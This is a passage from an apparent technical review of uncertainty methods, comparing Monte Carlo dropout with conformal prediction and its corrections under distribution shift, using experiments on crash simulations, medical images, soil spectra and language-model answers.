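The strongest result in favour of dropout comes from car engineering. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained networks to approximate a simulation of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. The inputs were the beam's shape and the thicknesses of its two steel parts, and the output was the beam's deformation at 101 moments during the crash. The study used 85 simulations for training and five for testing.

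The dropout network learned its dropout rates during training, as in concrete dropout, and made 50 passes for each test. An ensemble of ten networks used the same architecture without dropout. Both methods used an interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean, which has a nominal level of about 95%. Chavare measured how often, across the 101 moments, the simulated displacement of one point on the front of the beam fell inside the interval.

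| | Learned dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, average of five simulations | 100% | 42.2% |
| Lowest coverage in one simulation | 100% | 5% |
| Average interval width | about 14 mm | 7.7 mm |
| Average prediction error | 4.50% | 2.89% |

The ensemble made better predictions but was severely overconfident. Nine of its ten networks agreed closely and shared the same error, so the spread of their predictions could not reveal it. The tenth had trained badly. It widened the intervals in three of the simulations, where coverage was 65% to 67%. In the other two, coverage was only 5% and 6%.

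The test used only five simulations, and the 101 moments within each are not independent, because a curve that is inside the interval at one moment is likely to be inside it at the next. A method whose intervals contained the whole curve in only 55% of crashes would still contain it in all five tests about 5% of the time. Chavare also checked only one of the beam's 13,882 points, so coverage elsewhere on the beam is unknown.

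Three of the five test beams may have been slightly outside the range of the training data, although the experiment wasn't designed to test distribution shift. Each had a part between 2.62 and 2.79 mm thick, while the stated range for that part ended at 2.6 mm. Chavare does not explain the discrepancy, and the stated range may be wrong instead.

The intervals also did not reliably identify the hardest cases. The simulation with the largest prediction error had the widest interval, but the one with the third-largest error had the narrowest. The training loss contained a term that pulls every dropout rate towards 50%, with its strength fixed at 0.001, although Chavare describes the method as free of settings that a user must tune. The rates started at 0.10 and ended between about 0.08 and 0.14. Changing the term's strength might have changed the rates and the interval widths.

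### Why the results differ

Observation noise probably explains much of the contrast between the crash simulation and the nine regression datasets. A simulation has no measurement error, so the spread of the dropout outputs had to cover only the network's errors. A wine score depends partly on things the chemical measurements do not capture, so its interval also needs a noise term.

Coverage also depends on whether the task is classification or regression, because a classifier doesn't need a separate noise term. Kompa and colleagues found that dropout sets covered at least 96% of the true labels on unaltered images, while dropout intervals on unshifted regression data had an average coverage of 60%.

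The dropout rate and the layers that use dropout also change the spread, and a setting that works for one network may not work for another. When Kompa and colleagues applied dropout only before the last layer, average coverage on the nine regression datasets was 18% instead of 60%. Diet and colleagues got good results for classification with a single dropout layer after the part of the network that extracts image features. That placement worked badly for locating objects, where dropout before the last layer gave better calibration. Of the detectors Müller and colleagues tested, Faster R-CNN was better calibrated with dropout in its earlier layers and RT-DETRx with dropout in its later ones.

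The quality of dropout's uncertainty estimates depends on the type of shift. The same CIFAR-10 networks kept 97% coverage when the images moved sideways but only 89% when they were corrupted. In Diet and colleagues' tests, dropout was better calibrated than the ensemble at locating objects in heavy fog but not in heavy rain, so a dropout network tested in fog still has to be tested in rain.

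## Controlled experiments on conformal prediction under shift

Conformal thresholds computed for 90% coverage before a distribution shift have given from 3% to 98% coverage after it. Average coverage can also stay high while the prediction sets miss most cases of one class. Several corrections that need no new labels usually raise coverage, but unlabelled data alone can't show whether they have raised it enough.

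### One threshold or one per class

Alongside their proofs, Han and colleagues tested how well thresholds set on old data work under six shifts. In three of them, a network identifies human actions from recordings of a moving skeleton. One shift changes the people recorded, another changes the camera angles, and the third changes the dataset and the sensor used to make it. In the other three, CLIP, a network that matches images to written descriptions, labels pictures. One of these shifts adds pixel noise to the new pictures. In the other two, the thresholds are set on clip art or sketches and the new pictures are photographs.

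The researchers compared a single conformal threshold with Mondrian calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each class. Both methods used the same network, labelled old data and test cases, so only the thresholds differed. They repeated each comparison on ten random splits of the data and averaged the results for each class. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for a single threshold and the figure after it is for one per class. The nominal level is 90%.

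| Shift | Classes | Marginal coverage | Weakest tenth of classes | Weakest class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, new people | 60 | 88.1% → 88.1% | 73.5% → 81.0% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| Actions, new camera angles | 60 | 92.4% → 92.8% | 82.6% → 89.7% | 80.3% → 87.5% | 4.17 → 5.21 |
| Actions, new dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
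| CIFAR-100, added noise | 100 | 83.8% → 82.4% | 56.4% → 70.6% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.56 → 3.61 |
| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 81.5% → 89.3% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 86.9% → 78.0% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

Mondrian calibration raised coverage in the weakest tenth of classes by 7 to 14 percentage points under shifts to new people, new camera angles and noisy images, and it added about one label to the average prediction set.

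It had almost no effect when both the dataset and the sensor changed. Coverage stayed near 50%, and for one of the five actions the sets almost never contained the true label. The sets averaged 0.72 labels, so at least 28% of them must have been empty. Empty sets can warn a user that something has changed, but an implementation that replaces them with the most probable label removes that warning.

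On Office-Home, coverage rose above the nominal level, probably because photographs are easier for CLIP to classify than clip art. One class still had only 19% coverage. If all 65 classes were equally common, that class would account for about two thirds of all misses but lower marginal coverage by only 1.2 points. Chance can't explain coverage this low, since there were about 67 photographs per class. Mondrian calibration raised coverage of the weakest class to 86% but doubled the size of the prediction sets.

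On DomainNet, Mondrian calibration nearly tripled the size of the sets, yet coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell in all ten splits. This is likely because a class's difficulty in sketches poorly predicts its difficulty in photographs. A class that is easy to recognise in sketches gets a low threshold, which is too low if its photographs are harder. The high thresholds for classes that are hard to recognise in sketches add unnecessary labels to the sets for photographs.

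Han and colleagues point out that no one could have predicted from the old thresholds alone which of these outcomes would occur. Switching to another network and other nonconformity scores did not remove the shortfall for the action recordings. Weighting the calibration cases by estimated density ratios raised coverage for many actions when the people changed, but left others well below 90%.

A correction designed for the wrong kind of shift can reduce coverage. In simulated data where only the class frequencies changed, a single unweighted threshold covered the weakest class 88% to 89% of the time. With density-ratio weights, which assume a covariate shift, coverage of the weakest class fell to between 80% and 87%.

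New labels helped only when there were enough of them. Mondrian thresholds based on 19 new labels per class gave 75.7% coverage in the weakest tenth of classes on the recordings of new people, with 7.0 labels per prediction set. Thresholds from the old data, based on about 334 examples per class, gave 79.3% with 4.6 labels per set. The new thresholds began to do better than the old ones at about 42 labels per class, or 2,520 in total. Measured coverage in the weakest tenth was only 83.6% with all the available labels. This is partly because the test set was small, so ranking classes by measured coverage puts those with unlucky test samples at the bottom.

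### Tissue and skin images

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested adaptive prediction sets on detecting tumours in small patches of tissue images from 50 microscope slides, made at five clinics, and on telling seven skin conditions apart. They trained five networks for each task and drew ten calibration sets for each network, with 1,000 tissue patches or 500 skin photographs per set. The networks classified 97.6% of the tissue patches and 77.8% of the skin photographs correctly when the test images came from the same source as the training images.

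Coverage matched the nominal level on those test images. It fell below that level when the researchers trained and calibrated on three clinics and tested on the other two. The guarantee also failed when they kept the original clinics but resampled the test patches to change the proportion with tumours. No image had changed, so the cause must have been a difference in coverage between the two classes. The skin photographs showed such a difference directly, with coverage too high for ordinary moles and too low for all six other conditions, including melanoma, although marginal coverage was right.

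Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled patches from the two new clinics restored coverage, but coverage may be lower when a hospital examines new patients. The two clinics probably supplied only about 20 slides, so many calibration and test patches must have come from the same slides. Patches from a new patient's slide may resemble the calibration patches less than the test patches did.

When users know the new class frequencies, for instance from past patient records, Mehrtens and colleagues advise resampling or reweighting the calibration set to match. They also ask whether a clinic that collects many new labels would do better to train the classifier on them.

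They see little practical value in prediction sets for tasks with few classes. A tumour detector can return "tumour", "healthy" or both, and a set with both labels gives the pathologist no information. Two detectors can each have 90% coverage even if one returns a single correct label for 80% of patches and the other returns both labels for 90%. When the researchers grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most of the sets contained conditions from both groups, so they gave no guidance on treatment. High accuracy is also a problem when the nominal coverage level is low. The tissue classifier was right on 97.6% of patches from familiar clinics, so a user there could get more than 90% coverage from its top label alone.

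Some researchers use conformal prediction to pick out reliable answers by accepting only cases where the prediction set has one label. Mehrtens and colleagues advise against this because the guarantee does not apply to one-label sets separately. They recommend selective classification, which gives an answer only if the network's confidence exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off is set using labelled data so that, with a chosen probability, the accepted answers reach a stated accuracy. On the tissue images this needed many more labels, and 10,000 calibration patches allowed higher guaranteed accuracies than 1,000. Selective classification also relies on new cases resembling the calibration cases, so it does not solve the problem of moving to a new clinic.

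### Pseudo-calibration

Recalibration at a new clinic requires diagnoses, which may take weeks to arrive. Pseudo-calibration uses the network's own answers instead. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, analyse the simplest version, which has four steps:

1. Run the network on unlabelled new images.
2. Treat its top label for each image as the true label.
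3. Compute the nonconformity scores of these labels, and take the usual conformal threshold.
4. Use this threshold to build the prediction sets for further new images.

In these experiments, the nonconformity score for a label is the highest raw score among the other labels minus the label's own raw score. If a network gives raw scores of 5 for tumour, 3 for cyst and 1 for healthy tissue, the nonconformity scores are −2, 2 and 4. The top label always has a negative score and the others have positive ones. A threshold based only on top labels is therefore negative, so each set contains either the top label or nothing, and coverage cannot exceed the network's accuracy. At a nominal level of 80%, about 80% of the sets contain one label and 20% are empty, however severe the shift.

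A set misses the true label only if the top label's score is above the threshold or the top label is wrong. The first happens with a probability of at most α, so coverage is at least 1 − α minus the network's error rate on the new images. Since that error rate is unknown without labels, Siahkali and colleagues replace it with an upper limit:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − L − Gρ

L is the network's loss on old images, which counts wrong answers in full and correct answers with a narrow margin in part. ρ is the average distance that the images in each class have moved, and G caps how much the network's margin can change per unit of distance. The theorem assumes that class frequencies stay the same, and its limit can be very loose. On mildly altered CIFAR-100 images, even the loss measured with the new labels was 63%, which reduces the limit to about 17%, while actual coverage was 42%.

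Siahkali and colleagues also propose a source-tuned version to raise the threshold. It keeps the top label for images where the network is confident, and replaces it with a random label where the entropy of the probabilities is above a cut-off. Random labels usually have higher scores, so they raise the threshold. The user tries 30 cut-offs on labelled old images and picks the highest that still gives nominal coverage. If a shift makes the network uncertain about more images, more of them get random labels and the threshold rises automatically.

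The source-tuned version never has lower coverage than plain pseudo-calibration, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it reaches the nominal level. The researchers tested both methods on images of digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR), changing the contrast, brightness and position and adding noise. Each cell of the table gives coverage and labels per set at a nominal level of 80%. Entropy scaling is a competing method.

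| Images | No correction | Plain pseudo-labels | Source-tuned | Entropy scaling | New true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mild | 72.1%, 0.7 | 78.4%, 0.8 | 90.1%, 1.0 | 98.9%, 2.0 | 79.8%, 0.8 |
| MNIST, strong | 23.9%, 0.4 | 33.4%, 0.8 | 52.5%, 2.3 | 61.7%, 3.1 | 80.3%, 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, mild | 75.9%, 0.9 | 70.0%, 0.8 | 90.1%, 1.5 | 77.2%, 1.0 | 80.2%, 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 30.0%, 0.8 | 29.1%, 0.8 | 78.4%, 4.8 | 38.6%, 1.2 | 80.0%, 5.1 |
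| CIFAR-100, mild | 75.4%, 4.5 | 42.0%, 0.8 | 93.1%, 15.2 | 94.8%, 17.3 | 79.6%, 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100, strong | 56.0%, 5.0 | 26.4%, 0.8 | 86.1%, 24.6 | 84.2%, 20.5 | 79.7%, 17.1 |

Plain pseudo-labels made coverage worse on both photograph datasets. The source-tuned version improved coverage in all nine settings but still missed the nominal level in three. It did worst on strongly altered digits, where nearly half of the prediction sets contained the network's top label but not the true one. On mildly altered CIFAR-100 images it overshot, and its prediction sets contained almost three times as many labels as necessary. The overshoot was much larger on corrupted ImageNet photographs at a nominal level of 90%, where the prediction sets had 99.2% coverage but contained an average of 508 of the 1,000 labels.

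Two methods that use the same score return identical sets at the same threshold. When Siahkali and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to give exactly 80% coverage, the sizes of the source-tuned sets and those based on new labels matched to within 0.01 labels. These corrections therefore only change the threshold and don't help the network separate the true label from the others.

### Entropy scaling

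Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, use a simpler sign of shift, the entropy of the network's probabilities for each new image. They take the 90th percentile of these entropies, h, and multiply all the probabilities by h², or leave them unchanged if h is below 1. They then apply the old threshold. If a label originally needed a probability of 0.30 to be included and h is 1.5, it now needs only 0.13. A second version also updates the network's weights on the new images to lower this entropy. Neither version has a coverage guarantee.

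The table shows the results on natural shifts at a nominal level of 90%.

| Test images | No correction | Entropy scaling | Scaling and updated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 81%, 2.5 labels | 91%, 7.6 labels | 91%, 8.7 labels |
| ImageNet-R, artistic and other renditions | 50%, 3.4 labels | 72%, 23.3 labels | 80%, 16.1 labels |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool a classifier | 3%, 3.4 labels | 27%, 15.1 labels | 30%, 10.1 labels |
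| iWildCam, wildlife | 84%, 3.9 labels | 88%, 5.5 labels | 89%, 5.6 labels |
| RxRx1, cells | 84%, 82 labels | 90%, 137 labels | 93%, 177 labels |
| FMoW, satellite images | 87%, 6.2 labels | 96%, 15.3 labels | 94%, 16.4 labels |

The size of the uncorrected sets gave little indication of when they failed. On the three ImageNet collections, the sets always had about three labels, even though coverage ranged from 81% down to 3%. Kasa and colleagues also tried adding labels until their total probability reached 90%, without any calibration. On ImageNet-R this gave 69% coverage, compared with 50% from split conformal prediction, because the sets grew to 21 labels. On the cell images it gave only 48%, so it isn't a safe replacement.

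Entropy scaling fails if a network stays confident while it makes mistakes. Its effect also depends on the number of classes. With two classes, the entropy can't exceed 0.69 in natural units, so h is always below 1 and the method changes nothing. It would be useless for a tumour detector that only chooses between "tumour" and "healthy". With ten classes the probabilities can grow at most about fivefold, and with 1,000 classes about 48-fold. This may help explain why the method did so little for CIFAR-10 in the earlier table.

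Siahkali and colleagues reproduced the ImageNet-R result almost exactly, with 72.15% coverage and 23.1 labels per set. The method's gains on that dataset are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one implementation.

### Multiple-choice answers from language models

Split conformal prediction works for multiple-choice questions as it does for images, because a language model can give each option a probability. An option's score is 1 minus its probability. Kumar and colleagues applied this method in 2023. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite that work in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* as evidence that coverage often falls when the test questions differ from the calibration questions.

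The same paper also reports a larger set of tests on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Each test used one of 17 subjects for calibration and another for evaluation, which gives 272 ordered pairs. The 16 open models tested, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are now several generations old. At a nominal level of 90%, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and several models fell short on more than half of the pairs.

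The size of the largest shortfalls is better evidence of a problem than how often coverage fell below 90%. Even without a shift, about half of the pairs would have measured coverage slightly below 90% by chance, but with roughly 590 questions per subject, the standard deviation from chance alone is less than two points. Averaging over all pairs would hide much of the failure because each pair occurs in both directions, and calibrating on an easy subject and testing on a hard one lowers coverage, while the reverse raises it.

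Lin and colleagues adapt density-ratio weighting to text. A second model converts each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier estimates the density ratios from these numbers. In ordinary weighting, the new question's own weight can be so large that the prediction set contains every option. Lin and colleagues replace this weight with the largest weight among the calibration questions.

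This raised median coverage for all 16 models, with a modest increase in set size. The gains were largest for the pairs with the lowest coverage, so the method does more than enlarge all the sets equally. But if a few calibration questions carry most of the weight, the threshold can still become infinite. At a nominal level of 90%, this can happen once the effective sample size falls below 81. The method also needs a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject, and its theorem still allows coverage to fall by an amount that depends on how much the scores have changed. The researchers compared it only with ordinary conformal prediction, so its advantage over other corrections is unknown.

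### Filtering factual claims

Free-text answers have no fixed list of options. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes Mohri and Hashimoto's 2024 solution, which removes doubtful claims from an answer. A language model splits the answer into claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. People check the claims in a set of calibration answers, and the procedure finds the lowest cut-off for each answer that removes every false claim. The conformal threshold is the usual quantile of these cut-offs.

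Suppose an answer has four claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the third is false. To remove it, the cut-off must be just above 0.60, which also removes the fourth claim, even if it is true. With 99 calibration answers and a nominal level of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest cut-off. Under exchangeability, at least 90% of new answers will contain no false claims after filtering. An answer with every claim removed also counts as a success, so the number of claims removed matters as much as width does for a prediction set.

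*Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested a similar filter on image descriptions. The filter reached its target over 50 random splits of the data, which introduce no shift. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a shift by calibrating a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applying it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The share of answers without false claims could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high. A company that replaces its language model therefore can't assume that the old threshold still works, even if its customers keep asking the same questions.

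The settings used to run a model can also affect coverage. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight language models on four benchmarks under 12 configurations. These differed in temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable answers, and in quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. They found that coverage measured with the same configuration for calibration and testing can be substantially higher than coverage in deployment. The effect varied in size between models and datasets.

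For example, suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the second is correct. The correct option's score is 0.70, so the prediction set includes it at a threshold of 0.75. If an engineer halves the temperature, the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16. The correct option's score rises to 0.84, so the set leaves it out, although the question and the model's weights are the same.

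Some shifts cause no clear loss. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested detectors of false statements by language models on changing mixtures of data. Ordinary conformal prediction's recall roughly followed its target but varied more from test to test than that of a method that adapted to the mixture. Users of a deployed chatbot may also phrase questions differently or ask about recent events, and changing the exam subject imitates only part of that. Lin and colleagues list paraphrased questions and outdated knowledge as shifts that still need testing.

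### From benchmark shifts to a live system

Artificially corrupting inputs lets researchers vary the strength of a shift while keeping the true labels. In Kasa and colleagues' tests, coverage at a nominal level of 90% fell from 79% with the weakest random noise to 7% with the strongest. Such a test can show which changes a network is sensitive to, but a hospital can't use it to estimate its own coverage unless it knows how strong the noise in its scans is and whether noise is the main shift.

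Coverage can fall on newly collected test sets even when the images have no visible damage. The photographs in ImageNet-V2 were meant to resemble the original ImageNet ones, yet coverage fell from 90% to 81%. Siahkali and colleagues found larger losses on two new test sets for CIFAR-10, where coverage without correction was 66% and 64% at a nominal level of 80%. The source-tuned method raised these figures to 92% and 88%, with more than two labels per prediction set. A monitoring system that checks only for blur or noise might miss such shifts.

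Most benchmark pairs also replace all the old data at once, whereas the data in a live system may change gradually. Kasa and colleagues simulated gradual change by increasing the strength of corruption in steps while varying its type at random. Entropy scaling with an updated network averaged 88% coverage, but in the worst run of 128 images its coverage was 20 points off target. An adaptive method from Gibbs and Candès, which saw the true label after every prediction, averaged 90% coverage and was at most 7 points off. However, its sets contained 101 labels on average, compared with 22 for entropy scaling, partly because it did not update the network.

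In practice, old and new conditions often occur side by side. If coverage is 50% on the tenth of a hospital's scans that come from a new scanner and stays at 90% on the rest, marginal coverage is still 86%. The hospital would need about 300 randomly chosen labelled scans to clearly distinguish that four-point gap from chance. If it suspected the new scanner, 20 labelled scans from that machine would usually be enough to detect the low coverage.

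## Experiments that run both methods on the same data

In direct comparisons on familiar data, conformal prediction has usually reached its nominal coverage, while raw dropout intervals have fallen short. Calibrating the dropout intervals with conformal prediction corrects their average coverage on such data. On unfamiliar data, the calibrated intervals can still miss most true values, and calibration sometimes makes coverage worse.

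### Clay content from infrared spectra

Huang, Padarian and colleagues (2025), in *Using Monte Carlo conformal prediction to evaluate the uncertainty*, compared three kinds of 90% interval for a network that predicts a soil's clay content from its mid-infrared spectrum. The data were 39,177 samples from a US soil library. The researchers trained the network only on soils with less than 40% clay and kept the other 3,686 soils for an out-of-domain test.

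The network had four dropout layers with a rate of 20%. The dropout interval ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the predictions from 100 passes. The conformal interval used the absolute residual as its score, so it had the same width for every soil. The combined method extended both ends of each dropout interval by a fixed margin computed from a calibration set. Widths in the table are in percentage points of clay.

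| | Dropout | Conformal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, familiar soils | 74% | 91% | 91% |
| Coverage, out-of-domain soils | 11% | 32% | 26% |
| Average width, familiar soils | 5.56 | 11.11 | 9.05 |
| Average width, out-of-domain soils | 6.90 | 11.11 | 10.43 |

On familiar soils, the combined intervals were 19% narrower than the conformal ones at the same coverage, so the dropout spread must have carried some information about which soils were hard to predict. A single fixed width could hardly have been much smaller than the conformal one, although Huang and colleagues call the conformal intervals overly conservative. The network's root mean square error was 3.39 points, and normally distributed errors of that size need an interval of about ±5.6 points for 90% coverage, which is the width that conformal prediction produced.

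Part of dropout's shortfall probably comes from noise in the laboratory measurements. These intervals leave out that noise, as did the intervals in the regression tests by Kompa and colleagues. The combined method adds a margin of about 1.7 points on each side, which makes up for the omission on average.

On the clay-rich soils, the dropout intervals widened by 24% and the combined ones by 15%, while the conformal ones stayed the same width. Conformal prediction still had the highest coverage because its intervals were already the widest. The root mean square error nearly tripled, to 9.65 points, so the 24% increase in the width of the dropout intervals was far too small. Most of the network's predictions stayed below 40% clay, the highest value in its training data. All 100 dropout passes came from that one trained network, so they tended to err in the same direction, and their spread could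 not measure this shared error.

Dropout reacted much more strongly in an earlier study by Padarian and colleagues (2022). When they trained a network on mineral soils and tested it on organic ones, the dropout intervals became five times as wide. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the spectra. Organic soils have distinctive peaks, whereas the spectrum of a clay-rich soil looks much like that of a soil with less clay. A network can be badly wrong about an input that looks ordinary, and dropout may then give little warning.

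The researchers defined the out-of-domain soils by their measured clay content, so a user could not reliably identify them before the laboratory result arrived. Reweighting the calibration set would not help either, because it contains no soils above 40% clay. If a survey had the same mixture of soils as the full dataset, overall coverage would be about 85% for both the conformal and the combined intervals, a modest shortfall that would hide the failure on clay-rich soils.

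### Stretching the dropout intervals

The fixed margin adds the same amount to every interval. Dividing each residual by the dropout spread instead stretches each interval in proportion to that spread. The score is then

|y − m(x)| / s(x)

where m(x) is the mean of the dropout outputs and s(x) is their standard deviation. With a conformal threshold of q, the interval for a new input is m(x) ± q · s(x).

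Suppose a laboratory has measured nine calibration soils and wants 80% coverage. The invented figures below are percentages of clay, apart from the scores.

| Dropout mean | Standard deviation | Measured clay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 0.4 |
| 25.0 | 2.0 | 23.4 | 0.8 |
| 18.0 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 1.1 |
| 31.0 | 2.0 | 28.0 | 1.5 |
| 8.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 22.0 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 2.4 |
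| 15.0 | 1.0 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| 35.0 | 2.0 | 28.6 | 3.2 |
| 10.0 | 1.0 | 14.5 | 4.5 |

If the dropout outputs are roughly normal, the raw 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the mean. This interval covers only the first three of the nine soils. The conformal threshold is the eighth smallest score, 3.2, so every interval becomes 2.5 times as wide. For a new soil with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the raw interval is 18.1 to 21.9 and the stretched one is 15.2 to 24.8. If the new soil is exchangeable with the nine, the stretched interval has 80% coverage on average over calibration sets.

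Now suppose the laboratory receives a soil with 52% clay, and the network predicts 36% with a standard deviation of 2. The interval is 29.6% to 42.4%, which doesn't include the true value. To include it, the standard deviation would have to be at least 5. The threshold came from soils where the error was rarely more than 3.2 times the standard deviation, so it is too low for soils where that ratio is larger.

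The loss of coverage depends on how much s(x) grows compared with the errors. If errors are normally distributed, proportional to s(x) on familiar soils and three times as large on unfamiliar ones, a method calibrated for 90% has the following coverage on the unfamiliar soils:

| Change in s(x) | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Falls by half | 22% |
| Stays the same | 42% |
| Grows by a quarter | 51% |
| Doubles | 73% |
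| Triples | 90% |

The first row is possible because dropout's spread can shrink on some unfamiliar inputs, such as darker images. Stretched intervals would then do worse than conformal intervals of fixed width. A fixed margin limits this problem, but it also reduces any useful widening, as the soil study showed. These figures are also optimistic for soils like those with more than 40% clay, because they are based on the assumption that errors fall equally on both sides of the prediction.

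### Tests of conformalised dropout

The soil researchers adapted their combined method from MC-CP, which Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu presented in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification Using Conformalised Monte Carlo Prediction* (AAAI 2024). MC-CP stops the dropout passes once the variance of the outputs has settled. With a maximum of 1,000 passes, early stopping halved the average number of passes and cut the time per image from 35.5 to 18.0 seconds. The reduction would matter less to a user who runs 100 passes, as the soil researchers did.

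Bethell and colleagues tested MC-CP on five regression datasets with a target coverage of 90%, using networks that predict a lower and an upper quantile. Coverage was 21% to 70% for the ordinary quantile networks, 72% to 86% with dropout, 90% to 96% with conformalised quantile regression and 93% to 98% with MC-CP. They count the highest coverage as an advantage, but 98% coverage with a 90% target normally means that the intervals are wider than necessary. In their plot of Boston house prices, the MC-CP intervals were slightly wider than those from conformalised quantile regression.

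The excess may arise because the algorithm, as they describe it, computes calibration scores from the ordinary network and uses dropout only when it makes a prediction. The margin is therefore sized to correct the ordinary intervals, but the method adds it to dropout intervals that already cover more. The rank argument also no longer applies, because calibration cases and new cases go through different procedures. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by running dropout on their calibration soils too.

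The calibration sets were also very small, at 2% of the test data. The Boston dataset contains 506 houses, so even if a fifth of them were test cases, only two would be used for calibration. The conformal rule requires at least nine calibration cases to give a finite interval at 90% coverage.

The results for images were mixed. At a nominal level of 95%, MC-CP had fewer misses and slightly smaller sets on all five datasets than RAPS, a version of adaptive prediction sets that penalises long lists of labels. On CIFAR-10, MC-CP missed 1.5% of true labels with 4.1 labels per set, while RAPS missed 3.3% with 4.4. A simpler conformal method came much closer to the requested 5% error rate, missing 5.1% with 3.5 labels per set. The networks were small and had little training, and the ordinary one misclassified 38% of the CIFAR-10 images. Bethell and colleagues did not test any distribution shift.

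*Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (Nava, Johny and colleagues, 2026) combines the methods by changing which percentiles of the dropout outputs form the interval. An 80% interval would normally run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If that range covers too few calibration cases, the method might use the 2nd to the 98th instead. But the interval cannot extend beyond the most extreme dropout outputs, so the method may fail if their spread is far too small.

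The experiment consisted of 20 trials on each of five datasets, with 562 cases for training, 188 for calibration and 250 for testing. The table gives average coverage and interval width at a nominal level of 80%.

| Dataset | Raw dropout | Conformal, fixed width | Conformalised quantile regression | Conformalised dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 67%, 0.61 | 87%, 1.05 | 81%, 0.76 | 81%, 0.84 |
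| GPU performance | 53%, 0.52 | 85%, 0.65 | 80%, 0.74 | 77%, 0.93 |
| Superconductors | 45%, 0.45 | 79%, 1.12 | 81%, 1.00 | 80%, 1.09 |
| Blog feedback | 50%, 0.30 | 83%, 0.32 | 81%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 |
| News popularity | 68%, 0.45 | 83%, 0.91 | 74%, 0.35 | 81%, 0.62 |

Calibration brought dropout's coverage from between 45% and 68% to within about three points of the nominal level on every dataset. Conformalised quantile regression still gave narrower intervals than conformalised dropout on all five datasets, with equal or higher coverage on four of them. On the GPU and blog data, even the fixed-width intervals were narrower and more reliable than those from conformalised dropout. The dropout spread on these two datasets was probably a poor guide to which cases were hard, so calibration widened many intervals unnecessarily to cover the large errors.

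The fixed-width intervals had higher coverage than expected, at 87% on concrete and 85% on GPU performance. With 188 calibration cases and continuous scores, average coverage should be about 80.4%, and chance alone would rarely move the average of 20 trials by more than two points. The excess suggests that these intervals were wider than the conformal rule requires. Correctly calibrated intervals would probably have been even narrower, which makes conformalised dropout look worse by comparison.

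Nava and colleagues value their method mainly because users can change the nominal level without the retraining that conformalised quantile regression requires. They built it into a design program for a maker of construction tools. The program searches for product designs with better predicted performance, so the designs it proposes can differ systematically from those used for calibration. They acknowledge this problem and expect dropout to give wider intervals for unfamiliar designs, but they leave a thorough test to future work. The soil results suggest that any widening could be much too small.

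### Entropy and set size

Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether the two methods assign high uncertainty to the same images. They used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They tested GoogLeNet and a much larger network, a version of VGG16 that first sorts items into broad categories. They measured dropout uncertainty as the entropy of the class probabilities averaged over 50 passes. They measured conformal uncertainty as the number of labels in each prediction set at a nominal level of 95%, using 2,000 calibration images and 8,000 test images.

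| | VGG16 version | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy without dropout passes | 93.0% | 89.7% |
| Calibration error, ordinary network | 5.66% | 2.82% |
| Calibration error, dropout | 5.61% | 1.37% |
| Conformal coverage | 95% | 95% |
| Average labels per set | 1.06 | 1.22 |

Monte Carlo dropout halved GoogLeNet's calibration error but barely changed the VGG16 version's error, and the VGG16 version stayed overconfident. Conformal prediction reached its nominal coverage with both networks. The more accurate network had smaller prediction sets, even though its probabilities were less reliable.

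Set size rose steadily with entropy in the VGG16 version, but with GoogLeNet, many low-entropy images still received large sets. A user who sent only high-entropy images to a human reviewer would therefore have missed some images whose conformal prediction sets contained more than one label.

Ruijs and colleagues attribute the mismatch to GoogLeNet's tendency to spread probability over several plausible classes. That can't be the whole explanation, because spreading probability also raises entropy. If a label needs a probability of at least 0.10 to enter the set, a prediction with three labels in its set has an entropy of at least about 0.64, the value for probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The prediction sets seem to come from the ordinary networks and the entropies from separately trained dropout versions, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between the networks rather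 than between the methods. The experiment also used no shifted images, so it doesn't show which signal would give a better warning after deployment.

### Predicting the effect of a treatment

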